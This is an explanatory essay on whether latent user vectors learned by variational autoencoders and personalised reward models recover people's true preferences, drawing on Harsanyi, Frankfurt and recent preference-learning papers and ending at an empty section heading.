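# Whether learned latent representations of behaviour can recover a person's true preferences

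## What recovering a person's true preferences would mean

A latent representation of behaviour is a short list of numbers that a machine-learning model computes from what a person has clicked, chosen or rated, and uses to predict what that person will do next. Video platforms and online shops use such models, and for them a good prediction may be enough. But some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, want the numbers to capture what the person prefers, so that a system could act on her behalf. Whether the numbers can do this depends partly on how the models work and partly on what "prefers" means, which economists and philosophers define in several ways.

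In 2019 Mozilla asked the public for stories about YouTube videos they regretted watching. One person had ended up watching a run of traffic-collision footage, including "videos where people clearly didn't survive the accident". For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), Mozilla then gave volunteers a browser extension for reporting videos they regretted. Between July 2020 and May 2021 Mozilla counted 3,362 reports from 1,662 people in 91 countries. In 71 per cent of the reports, YouTube had recommended the video. The reported videos drew 70 per cent more views a day than the other videos the volunteers watched. Research assistants judged that only about 12 per cent of the reported videos should not have been on YouTube, or in its recommendations, under the platform's guidelines. The figures don't measure how common regret is, because Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined, the reporters were volunteers,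 and the view counts include everyone on YouTube, many of whom may have had no regrets. They do show that a video can draw many views even though some viewers wish they had skipped it.

Suppose a viewer like the one with the collision videos clicked a crash video instead of a woodworking video 73 of the last 100 times the platform offered her the two side by side. She says she regrets nearly all of those clicks. A model trained on her history predicts her next click well. What has it learned about her?

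Her history is a *behaviour record*, which is the data a model has on one person, such as clicks, choices, ratings, comparisons or demonstrations. The model summarises this record with latent variables, quantities that nobody observes directly but that help explain what people do observe. For example, a teacher sees only a pupil's right and wrong answers in arithmetic, but a single number for the pupil's ability accounts for much of the pattern in those answers. A model of viewers uses more numbers, which nobody names in advance. The list of numbers for one person is her *user vector*, written $z$, and the space of all user vectors is the *latent space*. Several kinds of model produce user vectors, including the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress a record into $z$ and to predict behaviour from $z$.

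To get from a vector to a preference, a modeller needs a *reward function*, which scores outcomes for a person, with a higher score for what she prefers more. The modeller also needs an assumption about how scores turn into choices. A common one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that a person chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

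If the two rewards are equal, the chance of choosing A is one half. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is about 0.73. The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer rewards from clicks. Since the viewer clicks on crash videos 73 times in a hundred, it gives them a reward almost exactly 1 higher than the reward for woodworking. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both rewards would change nothing. But that 1 is just the number that makes the formula fit her clicks. It would be the same whether she clicked because she enjoys crashes, because she was tired, or because the thumbnail was lurid.

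Much of alignment research relies on some form of inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that three widely used families of methods assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the function from demonstrations, reinforcement learning from human feedback learns it from people's judgements of a model's outputs, and direct preference optimisation trains on such judgements without building a separate reward model. They dispute the assumption, arguing that preferences leave out much of the content of human values and that some values may be incommensurable. Whether a model has found a person's preferences is a separate question from whether an AI system should be built around them.

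*Value learning* is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people value and act on it. *Value Learning*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, credits the proposal to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Dewey's agent starts with a pool of possible utility functions, which serve the same purpose as reward functions. It assigns each one a probability based on its interactions so far, and chooses actions by their expected value across the whole pool. Suppose the pool for our viewer holds two candidates. Under one, she likes crash videos best; under the other, she likes woodworking best but gives in to crash videos when tired. If both candidates, with their assumptions about tiredness, predict 73 clicks in a hundred, her record doesn't change the odds between them. This is no problem for a platform built only to get the next click, but it is for a system meant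 to act on her behalf, because the two candidates call for different actions.

### Four things the model might have found

Three more facts about the viewer help distinguish the possibilities. At weekends, on a laptop in her workshop, she picks woodworking videos over crash videos. She also subscribes to a channel of Spanish lessons, but at any hour she chooses woodworking over them. If asked on a quiet morning, with her whole viewing history in front of her, she would rank the Spanish lessons first.

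| Target | What it is | The viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition to behave | A tendency to do certain things under certain conditions | Late at night, with autoplay on, one crash video follows another |
| Manifest preference | The ranking that her actual behaviour fits, mistakes and lapses included | Crashes, then woodworking, then Spanish (most of her record comes from nights) |
| Stable preference | A preference that persists at another time or in another setting | Woodworking over Spanish, but nothing settled between woodworking and crashes |
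| Endorsed preference | A preference she would stand by after informed reflection | Spanish, then woodworking, then crashes |

A disposition need not be a preference. Someone who lets the next video play has not ranked it above anything, and a person who always clicks the video in the top left corner has a predictable habit that fits no ranking of videos. Even deliberate choices may not fit a ranking. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites a study of two decision experiments in which about half of the participants chose in ways inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. A modeller who fits a reward function to such people will still get a result, because the Bradley–Terry formula treats every inconsistency as noise. Li also warns that preferences can reflect fleeting desires, and the viewer's late-night ranking, which reverses by Saturday afternoon,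 may be an example.

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished manifest from true preferences in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, an essay defending a utilitarianism based on preferences. He accepted a principle he called preference autonomy, which holds that in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". The distinction let Harsanyi keep this principle and still say that a person can want something bad for himself. Manifest preferences are those that observed behaviour reveals, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. When the two conflict, his behaviour can be judged mistaken by his own true preferences,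 without appeal to an outside standard.

Harsanyi returned to the subject about a decade later in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, where he called the two kinds of preference "actual" and "informed" and gave more concrete examples. Ron has pneumonia, and medicine A would cure him, but he asks for B because he wrongly thinks it is better. His actual preference is for B and his informed preference is for A. The paper also describes a drug addict who decides, after careful thought, that he would be better off without the drug, but gives in whenever the urge comes. Harsanyi takes the considered decision as the informed preference, provided that the addict seems serious about it, for instance because he seeks medical help. If the addict had decided after the same careful thought to carry on, Harsanyi would have accepted that too.

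In the 1992 paper, Harsanyi counts what people say they prefer, as well as what they choose, among their actual preferences, so the viewer's professed regret does not settle what she truly prefers either. He notes that people deceive themselves and come to profess preferences because they are fashionable or sophisticated, and a taste for Spanish lessons could easily be one of those. He also says that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. The best evidence for them may be other behaviour, such as the addict's visit to a doctor. If the viewer installed an app that locks her phone at eleven, that would be comparable evidence, but the video platform's record would not contain it.

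Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) approaches the problem through the structure of desire, without appealing to ideal information. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a person's will as the first-order desire that moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is the narrower desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. Someone can have a second-order desire without the matching volition. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his patients, but does not want the craving to move him to take the drug.

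Frankfurt then describes three addicts. One hates his addiction and wants a different desire to move him to act. Another, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should move him. The third is delighted to be an addict. All three take the drug, and a record of only their doses could be identical. Three viewers with the same 73 clicks in a hundred could differ in the same way. More data would not solve the problem for the wanton, because he has no second-order volition for a model to find. Whether he has an endorsed preference then depends on what he would think if he did reflect, and there may be more than one answer to that.

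Harsanyi's test and Frankfurt's can also give different results. Suppose the viewer wants to be rid of her desire for crash videos only because she read a false claim that watching them makes people drive worse. She has a second-order volition, so on Frankfurt's account her late-night will is not the one she wants. On Harsanyi's account, though, her wish rests on a factual error and might disappear if the error were corrected. The term *endorsed preference* draws on both accounts, since the person must stand behind the preference while knowing the relevant facts. T. M. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt, in later articles, also considers a person's attitude towards her higher-order desires, and makes having the will she wants depend on identifying wholeheartedly with some of her desires rather than others. A viewer may be ambivalent about her own regret, and some researchers have built models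 of users with inner conflicts.

### The argument from prediction to true preference

It takes six premises to get from the claim that a model predicts a person's behaviour to the claim that it has found that person's true preferences.

1. The user vector carries information about the individual.
2. It is the only representation that fits the record, up to harmless changes.
3. The groupings of people that it produces are real.
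4. It encodes preference, and not belief, bias or circumstance.
5. What it encodes is stable.
6. The person would endorse it.

Each of these conditions can fail and still leave something useful. Without information about the individual, a model's good predictions may reflect only what people in general watch. If crash videos are popular, the model can predict that our viewer will watch them and usually be right, without having learned anything about her in particular.

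A separate question is whether the vector is unique, since two models may predict her clicks equally well from quite different vectors. Some differences, like the extra ten on both rewards, are harmless, but others would change what an analyst concludes about her. If harmful differences remain, the vector is still useful for predicting her clicks and as a working summary of her record, but the analyst can't justify interpreting particular numbers, as in "she scores high on the seventh axis, so she likes danger".

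The premise about groupings is somewhat separate, because a claim about one viewer can be true even if there are no types of viewer. It matters when an analyst finds her in a cluster, labels the cluster "thrill-seekers", and treats the label as a fact about her. If the clusters are a product of the method, the analyst can say at most that her vector lies close to those of people with similar records.

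If the vector mixes preference with belief, bias and circumstance, it represents at most a manifest preference, and perhaps only a disposition. Ron's request for medicine B is a good guide to what he will ask for tomorrow, but not to what he should be given. Such predictions hold as long as the mixture stays the same, but they may fail if someone tells Ron the facts or switches off the viewer's autoplay.

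If a preference is really a person's own but not stable, recovering it shows only what she wanted during a particular period, such as on weekday nights one autumn. That may be enough for choosing tonight's film, but it is a weak basis for a system that acts for her over years. The LessWrong entry adds that human values are somewhat mutable and that an advanced AI could itself affect them. Stability also doesn't establish that a preference is really hers, since a bias can last a lifetime.

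A model that leaves out endorsement can still give an accurate account of what a person steadily wants, which is more than most models of behaviour could provide. But Frankfurt's unwilling addict may want his drug every day for twenty years, and a model could describe that desire correctly in every detail while leaving out that he wants to be free of it.

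## How a behaviour record becomes a vector for one person

A video platform can store a viewer's history as a long row of numbers, with a 1 for every video she has clicked and a 0 for every other video in the catalogue. Almost all of the numbers are zeros. To get a user vector, a modeller has to compress the row into far fewer numbers and check that they keep what matters. The usual test is whether a model can work out from the vector which videos she clicked. If it can, the vector is a good summary of her record.

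An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The *encoder* turns a behaviour record into a user vector $z$, and the *decoder* uses $z$ to predict the person's behaviour. Training adjusts both networks on many people's records to make the predictions match the records as closely as possible. Because $z$ is much shorter than the record, the encoder can't copy every click, and accurate predictions depend on it using patterns that many people share. If people who watch one crash compilation usually watch others, a single number in $z$ can stand in for dozens of clicks.

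### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) changed this design so that the encoder returns a range of plausible vectors for each record instead of a single vector. Training also penalises the encoder when this range moves away from the *prior*, a fixed distribution over $z$ that the model uses before it has any data on a person. The prior is usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each number in the vector.

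Suppose the vector has only one number. A round of training then goes like this:

1. The encoder takes in a person's record and returns a mean and a spread, say 0.8 and 0.6. Together they describe a bell curve of plausible values for $z$.
2. The model draws a value from that curve. It takes a random number from the standard bell curve, say −0.5, multiplies it by the spread and adds the mean, which gives 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.5.
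3. The decoder takes in 0.5 and returns a probability for each thing the person might have done.
4. The training procedure scores the probabilities against the actual record, subtracts the penalty, and adjusts both networks to raise the total.

The second step keeps all the randomness in a number that doesn't depend on the encoder. The training procedure can then calculate how a slightly different mean or spread would have changed the prediction, which is necessary for improving the encoder.

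The total in the last step is the *evidence lower bound*. For a record $x$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z \mid x)$ is the encoder's bell curve for this record, $p(x \mid z)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the record, and $p(z)$ is the prior. The first term is the average log probability of the actual record over draws of $z$, so it is high when the predictions are good. The second is the penalty. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two are the same. For a single number with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, against the standard prior, the penalty comes to

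$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2\right)$$

An encoder that returns the prior itself, with mean 0 and spread 1, incurs no penalty. Moving the mean to 1 adds a penalty of 0.5, and moving it to 2 adds a penalty of 2. Leaving the mean at 0 and halving the spread adds about 0.32. A person's vector therefore moves away from the average only when the move improves the prediction of her record enough to offset the penalty. For example, shifting the mean from 0 to 1 is worthwhile if it raises the average log probability of her record by more than 0.5, which roughly means making the record more than 1.65 times as probable. If few records allow such an improvement, the encoder may return the prior for everybody, a failure that researchers call posterior collapse.

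The objective's name comes from an identity in Kingma and Welling's paper. The "evidence" is the log probability of a record under the model, taking every possible $z$ into account. It equals $\mathcal{L}(x)$ plus the divergence between the encoder's bell curve and the posterior, which is the distribution over $z$ that Bayes' rule would give for that record. A divergence is never negative, so $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is a lower bound on the evidence. Raising $\mathcal{L}(x)$ makes the records more probable under the model, brings the encoder closer to the posterior, or does both. But the posterior is correct only relative to the decoder and the prior. If those two describe people badly, even an encoder that matches the posterior exactly can misrepresent a person.

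### Click and rating histories

In 2018 most research on recommender systems still relied on linear models, which score an item for a person by multiplying two short lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. *Variational Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering* (Liang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) used a VAE instead. Collaborative filtering uses the choices of people with similar records to predict what one person will choose. The data were film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix and a set of song plays covering 571,355 listeners and 41,140 songs. The average listener had played about one song in 700. Liang and colleagues called recommendation a "small-data" problem despite the size of the datasets, because each person's record is so thin.

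Their model compressed each record into 200 numbers, which the decoder turned into a probability for every item in the catalogue. Because the probabilities had to add up to one, the model could raise the probability of one item only by lowering those of others. In effect, it treated each click as a choice from the entire catalogue, although people choose from the few items on the screen. Liang and colleagues noted that a model could use information about what each person was offered, where a platform has it, but their basic record contained only the clicks. Such a record would show that our viewer clicked a crash video, but not that a woodworking video was beside it.

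The film data came as star ratings, which Liang and colleagues turned into clicks by keeping ratings of four stars or more and dropping the rest. A film that a person hated then looks the same as one she never saw. This is sensible for a recommender, which only has to find more films that she will rate highly, but it discards most of what she said about her dislikes before the data reaches the encoder.

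The researchers trained the model on one group of people, then gave the encoder 80 per cent of the history of each person in another group. The decoder had to rank the items so that the missing 20 per cent came near the top. On the MovieLens data the VAE scored 0.395, where 1 would mean that the top 20 places held as many of the missing films as possible. A standard linear model scored 0.360. Adding a new person also took little computation, because the trained encoder could turn her history into a vector in one pass through the network, whereas most linear models would have to run a fresh optimisation for her.

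Liang and colleagues got these results by weakening the penalty. They multiplied it by a weight, $\beta$, which they raised slowly from 0 during training. Performance on people outside the training group improved at first and then fell as $\beta$ approached 1, the value in the original objective, so they stopped raising it near the value that performed best. With $\beta$ below 1, the total is no longer a lower bound on the evidence, and the model gets worse at generating realistic histories. They accepted this because they needed the model only to make good recommendations.

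They also compared the VAE with an autoencoder that returned a single vector and had no prior. The VAE did better for people with few clicks, especially on the MovieLens data, where some people had only a handful. The simpler model did better for the most active MovieLens users. A prior would be expected to have this effect, since it steadies the estimate when a record is short but can make it worse when the record is long enough to give a good estimate on its own.

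### Learning a reward for each person

Liang and colleagues' decoder predicts clicks directly. A reward function is more useful for value learning because it can score options the person has never encountered. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) built a VAE whose decoder is a reward function. They wanted to fix a problem with the standard way of training language models on human judgements, which fits one reward function to everybody. If half of a chatbot's users want detailed answers and half want concise ones, a single function will give both kinds about the same reward, which matches neither group's preferences.

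In Variational Preference Learning (VPL), the reward is $r(s, z)$, where $s$ is an option, such as a chatbot's answer, and $z$ is the user vector. The same network computes everyone's rewards, and only $z$ differs from person to person. The probability that a person prefers $s_A$ to $s_B$ still follows the Bradley–Terry model, but the reward difference is now $r(s_A, z) - r(s_B, z)$.

The behaviour record is now a set of labelled comparisons. Write $C$ for a set of $N$ comparisons by one person, each consisting of two options and a label $y$ that shows which one she preferred. The objective is

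$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C)}\big[\log p(y \mid s_A, s_B, z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

The outer average runs over people, over sets $C$ of comparisons from each person, and over the comparison $(s_A, s_B, y)$ that the model must predict. The encoder's distribution $q(z \mid C)$ covers the vectors that could belong to somebody who gave the answers in $C$. The first term inside the brackets is high when the rewards computed from such vectors predict the same person's choice. The second is the VAE penalty again, which grows as $q(z \mid C)$ moves away from the prior $p(z)$. Poddar and colleagues describe $z$ as the hidden context behind a person's reward function, and suggest that it might stand for their lived experience or the style of answer they like. The objective doesn't distinguish between these, because any information in $z$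 that helps to predict the choice raises the first term.

For language models, Poddar and colleagues passed each prompt and answer through an existing model and kept the list of numbers it computed. A small network combined the two lists for each comparison, and an attention layer, which weighs the items in a set against one another, merged the set into a mean and a spread for $z$. The reward network then took in $z$ and the numbers for a new answer. During training, they paired each labelled comparison with four or eight different sets of comparisons by the same person, which they found essential on larger datasets. A robot or chatbot can use a person's vector to choose actions that score well for her, although Poddar and colleagues first had to rescale the rewards, because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards.

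In the language-model experiments, $z$ had 512 or 1,024 numbers, but the encoder typically worked from eight comparisons. Eight answers to a given set of two-way questions can form only 256 patterns, so the vector doesn't hold 512 separate facts about the person. Nearly everything in it comes from what the encoder has learned about other people, and her answers determine where it places her among them.

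The encoder needs more than one comparison from each person. Suppose a chatbot company collects a single comparison from each of a thousand users, and 500 choose the detailed answer. The users might be split into two camps, each always choosing the same way, or they might all be indifferent and pick at random. The data would look the same in both cases, so no model could learn from them that users differ in their taste for detail. A second such comparison from each user would distinguish the two cases, because people in camps would repeat their first choice every time, while people picking at random would repeat it half the time.

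Even when people's preferences differ, many comparisons don't show it. For one test, Poddar and colleagues simulated two groups who both liked birds best and rabbits least, and disagreed only about cats and dogs. Of the six possible pairings of animals, only cats against dogs reveals a person's group. The researchers gave the encoder only cat–dog comparisons. If they had chosen pairings at random, one comparison would have had a one in six chance of revealing the group, and eight would have had about a 77 per cent chance. A person may also pick the answer she likes less by mistake, and further comparisons reduce the effect of that mistake.

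### A worked example

A toy version of VPL shows how much of a person's vector comes from their choices and how much from the prior. Let $z$ be a single number with the standard prior, and suppose a person chooses a detailed answer over a concise one with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2z})$. A person with $z = 0$ is indifferent, one with positive $z$ prefers detail, and one with negative $z$ prefers brevity.

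A new user chooses the detailed answer once. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each value of $z$ is now proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the chance of that choice. Small positive values gain most. Very large ones predict the choice even better, but the prior makes them rare. After $n$ detailed choices and no concise ones, the most probable value satisfies

$$z = \frac{2n}{1 + e^{2z}}$$

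| Detailed choices in a row | Most probable $z$ | Predicted chance that the next is detailed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 74% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 88% |
| 20 | 1.59 | 96% |

The prediction of 74 per cent depends on the prior as well as on the user's one choice. Without the prior, the modeller would look for the value of $z$ that made the choice most probable, but no such value exists because a larger $z$ always fits better. The model would then predict detailed answers with near certainty. The prior keeps $z$ at 0.52. If the prior had a standard deviation of 2, the same choice would put $z$ at 0.98 and the prediction at 88 per cent, the same result as four choices of the detailed answer under the original prior.

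Changing the weight on the penalty has the same effect. In this example, setting $\beta$ to one quarter makes the best possible encoder treat each choice as four identical ones. That may improve predictions, as it did for Liang and colleagues, but it makes the encoder more confident than Bayes' rule allows. Poddar and colleagues went further in some tests. They cycled the weight between 0 and 1 in the simulated robot tasks, set it to 0.0001 in the pets test, and set it to 0 in a test where simulated users judged chatbot answers by a single quality, such as honesty. With no penalty, nothing discourages the encoder from shrinking the spread of $z$, so a narrow spread is not good evidence that the model has learned much about the person.

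As the record grows, the prior matters less. The same toy model can be applied to the video viewer, with crash videos in place of detailed answers. She chose 73 crash videos in a hundred choices, so her most probable $z$ is 0.49 and the predicted chance that she chooses another is just under 73 per cent, about a quarter of a percentage point below her observed rate. She therefore gets almost the same vector and prediction as the chatbot user with one choice. But her estimate is much more certain, since the spread of $z$ is about 0.11 for her and 0.75 for the chatbot user. A system that stores only one value of $z$ for each person loses that difference. Liang and colleagues' recommender, for instance, used only the mean when it ranked items.

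Some researchers have tried to build better priors. *Enhancing VAEs for Collaborative Filtering* (2019) argues that the standard bell curve may be too restrictive for people's tastes, and replaces it with a mixture of several curves learned from the data. With that prior and a change to the networks, the model beat the best collaborative-filtering results of the time on standard datasets. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) work on a harder case, where each device keeps its own comparisons and they can't be pooled. With so few comparisons in one place, they say, the penalty outweighs the prediction term and $z$ falls back to the prior. They give each device a prior made from the distributions that other devices have learned, with more weight on the ones that suit it. Such a prior is a better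 guess about a stranger than a standard bell curve, but it is still based on other people's choices.

### Choosing the next question

An estimate of the uncertainty about $z$ can be used to choose which questions to ask. Poddar and colleagues choose the questions whose answers have the highest mutual information with $z$, which is the expected drop in uncertainty about $z$ after seeing the answer. A question that everybody answers the same way scores zero, and so does one that each person answers by tossing a coin. The best questions have answers that the model can't yet predict and that would differ for different values of $z$.

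In the toy example, the first choice between a detailed and a concise answer carries about 0.33 bits of information about $z$ (an ideal yes-or-no question provides one bit). After four detailed choices, a fifth question of the same kind carries only about 0.09 bits, since the answer is already predictable. Suppose instead that the chatbot offers a choice between a detailed answer and a very long one, and that the chance of choosing the very long one is $1/(1 + e^{-(2z - 2)})$. The user's choice is now hard to predict, and it carries about 0.19 bits, about twice as much as repeating the old question.

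Poddar and colleagues' procedure is less flexible than this. It draws batches of comparisons from the dataset, estimates how much each would reveal about a user, and keeps the best one. This happens once, after training, so every new user gets the same questions. Even so, in their simulated tasks the chosen questions worked as well as about twice as many random ones. But the method depends on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. If everyone in the training data differed only in their taste for detail, the method would keep selecting questions about detail and would miss that a particular user cares far more about whether the answer cites its sources.

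### Other ways to represent a person

VPL is one of several ways to turn a behaviour record into a representation of one person, and each makes its own assumption about how people differ.

| Design | What stands for the person | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned encoder | A vector that feeds into a shared reward network | People with similar answers want similar things, in whatever way the network has learned |
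| Reward factors | Weights on a few shared reward functions | Everyone cares about the same few things, to different degrees |
| Ideal point | A location in the latent space | She has a favourite kind of option and likes others less the further they are from it |
| Prototypes | A position near one or more typical profiles | People resemble a small number of types |
| Discrete code | One or more entries from a fixed list | People with the same code can be treated alike |
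| Written summary | A few sentences about her | What matters about her tastes can be put into words |

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use reward factors. A person's reward for an answer is a weighted sum,

$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_i^j\, \phi^j(x, y)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, the $\phi^j$ are reward functions that everyone shares, and the weights $\lambda_i^j$ are the user vector. One shared function might score length and another formality. The training procedure learns these functions from many people's comparisons, and the modeller doesn't have to name them. *LoRe* (2025) also splits rewards into shared parts, under the name low-rank reward modelling, and reports that its method adapts better to new users than earlier ones did.

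Once the shared functions are fixed, finding a newcomer's weights is ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which is equivalent to a bell-curve prior. The worked example above is this method with a single shared function, on which the detailed answer scores 2 more than the concise one. VPL's encoder turns answers into a vector in one pass, using a general rule it has already learned. Shenfeld and colleagues instead solve a small new problem for each person, which takes more computation but always uses all of her answers. They also choose each question based on her earlier answers, looking for a pair of responses for which the weights that still seem plausible give the most different predictions. In their tests, 15 questions chosen this way achieved what took more than 40 random questions.

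Shenfeld and colleagues compared three of the designs on a dataset in which language models played 84 users, each with two traits, such as a liking for short answers. After 5, 10 and 20 answers from a new user, reward factors scored 77, 83 and 85 per cent, VPL scored 78, 80 and 80 per cent, and PAL, an ideal-point method by Chen and colleagues, scored 56, 59 and 61 per cent. The paper's text says the figures measure how well each method predicts preferences between unseen answers, but the caption calls them win rates. VPL did about as well as reward factors after 5 answers but stopped improving after 10, which suggests that its encoder had trouble using longer records. However, the simulated users may have suited reward factors, because a person built from two separate traits is already close to a weighted sum.

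Real tastes don't always add up like that. If one shared function scores length, a user with a positive weight on it will always prefer a longer answer, other things being equal. An ideal-point model can represent someone who likes answers of about 200 words and dislikes answers of 50 or 2,000. Reward factors can do this too, but only if the training data led the model to learn a shared function for closeness to 200 words. Adding functions lets the model represent more kinds of taste, but there are then more weights to estimate. Shenfeld and colleagues used a dataset of opinions from around the world, which they filled out with judgements by language models. When each new user gave 40 answers, going beyond six functions brought little further gain.

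They also tested the method on 28 volunteers, using the shared functions learned from the simulated users. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 comparisons set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one answer was the usual output of the language model GPT-4o and the other was a version adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77 per cent). This is decent evidence that weights set from a few minutes of comparisons can work on new prompts for real people. Each volunteer made all 30 comparisons in one sitting, so the test can't show whether the weights would still match their preferences a week later.

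Prototypes and codes make a stronger assumption, that people fall into groups. In Koo and colleagues' method, a central server sorts the devices into equal-sized groups, and an added term in the training objective then pulls each device's vectors towards one of a fixed number of prototypes. This helps keep the vector for a sparse record from collapsing into the prior, but it would do so even if the population had no natural groups. A single discrete code assumes even more, because two people with the same code get the same predictions, however different their records are.

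A written summary has the advantage that the person can read it and object. The opinion dataset in Shenfeld and colleagues' study included short instructions that participants had written to tell a chatbot how to behave. A language model acting as judge preferred answers that followed these instructions to unpersonalised answers 61.9 per cent of the time. For answers based on reward factors, the figure was 76.7 per cent after five comparisons and 80.2 per cent after ten. The comparisons contained information that the instructions did not. It is harder to tell from these scores whether that information reflects a preference the person would endorse. Our viewer would probably put Spanish lessons at the top of her own summary, and a test against her clicks would count that as an error.

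## How much the vector says about the individual

In Poddar and colleagues' pets test, the two simulated groups disagreed only about cats and dogs, so a single reward function for both groups still predicted 95 per cent of their choices. On the cat–dog pairings alone, it predicted 63 per cent, and it could do better than chance there only by matching the larger group's preference. VPL predicted every choice correctly in both tests.

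High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a user vector holds information about the individual. A better test is how much accuracy falls when a researcher removes the vector or replaces it with another user's.

### Simulated users

For a harder test, Poddar and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. They used the scores to simulate two types of user, one that always preferred the more helpful of two answers and one that always preferred the more honest. They then removed every pair on which the two types agreed or had no clear preference, which left about 4,000 pairs for each type. With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, a shared reward model predicted 49.84 per cent of the choices correctly and VPL predicted 74.75 per cent.

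The shared model's score results from how the researchers built the data. If two equally common types always give opposite answers, any single reward function is right about one and wrong about the other, so it scores 50 per cent. This makes the test very sensitive to information in $z$, but the 25-point gain doesn't show how much a vector would add for people who agree about most things.

The vector only had to record whether the user judges responses by helpfulness or honesty. The encoder received eight answers from each user, all to questions from a fixed pool of 100. The two types of user disagreed on every question in the pool, so one answer could in principle reveal a user's type, and an encoder could succeed by memorising which answers go with which type. Poddar and colleagues compare the pool to a survey that each new user fills in, and say that future work should learn from ordinary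 conversations instead.

They checked that the gain came from the users' answers by reversing some of the answers fed to the encoder after training. With a quarter of them reversed, VPL still beat the shared model. With half reversed, the answers carried no information about the user, and VPL did no better than the shared model. If the gain had come from VPL's extra layers rather than from the answers, VPL would still have done better with half of them reversed.

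With four types, one for each quality, the gain was smaller. The researchers removed only the pairs on which all four types agreed, so some of a user's answers could fit two or three types. The shared model scored 53.48 per cent and VPL 61.49 per cent. In a separate run with only the honesty type, an ordinary reward model reached 77 per cent. If the other types are about as predictable, VPL would have scored roughly the same with a vector that always identified the user's type, so it achieved about a third of the possible gain over the shared model.

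One of the robot simulations came closer to representing individual tastes. Each of its 100 simulated users had a ranking of five places in a home where a bowl could go, and VPL clearly outperformed the shared model. But there are only 120 ways to rank five places, and the users' rankings never changed.

### Posterior collapse

In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) retrained VPL on UltraFeedback with newer language models. When there were four types of user, VPL learned nothing about them. The table gives the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly. SPL, in the last column, is their modified version of VPL.

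| Test | Shared model | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues, two types (GPT-2) | 49.84 | 74.75 | – |
| Poddar and colleagues, four types (GPT-2) | 53.48 | 61.49 | – |
| Kim and Kim, two types (Llama-3.2-3B) | 62.25 | 62.37 | 63.28 |
| Kim and Kim, four types (Llama-3.2-3B) | 57.07 | 57.03 | 61.56 |

Kim and Kim measured how many of the 1,024 numbers in the vector were *active*, meaning that the mean the encoder gives the number has a variance above 0.005 across the test records. With four types, none of the numbers was active at any of the three penalty weights they tried, on either of two language models. This posterior collapse turned VPL into a shared reward model. When they replaced users' vectors with random draws from the prior, the predictions hardly changed. The encoder's output carried some signal early in training but then drifted towards the prior.

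They propose two causes. One is that the encoder has trouble compressing noisy choices and complex texts, so its output is unstable and the decoder learns to ignore it. The other is that the decoder already receives the prompt and the answer, and can often predict the choice from those alone. This could happen in the pets example, where a decoder can get about 95 per cent of the choices right from the animals alone. At the start of training $z$ is mostly noise, so using it may make the predictions worse. Once the decoder ignores $z$, the encoder can lower the training loss only by returning the prior, which avoids the penalty.

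The size of the penalty doesn't seem to explain the collapse by itself. A weaker penalty should make collapse less likely, but with two types, VPL collapsed at the smallest of the three weights and not at the middle one, on both language models. Poddar and colleagues had used a weight of 0 on this dataset. Kim and Kim did not try that weight, so their results don't show that the original model had collapsed, and its 25-point gain on two types is good evidence that it had not.

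Active vectors differ from user to user, but the differences don't necessarily help to predict anyone's choices. With two types and the middle weight, 88 per cent of the numbers were active, yet VPL beat the shared model by only 0.12 points. In another test, with four types and only two to four comparisons in each record, 31 per cent were active, and VPL scored 56.92 per cent against 56.94 for the shared model.

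### Reversing the record

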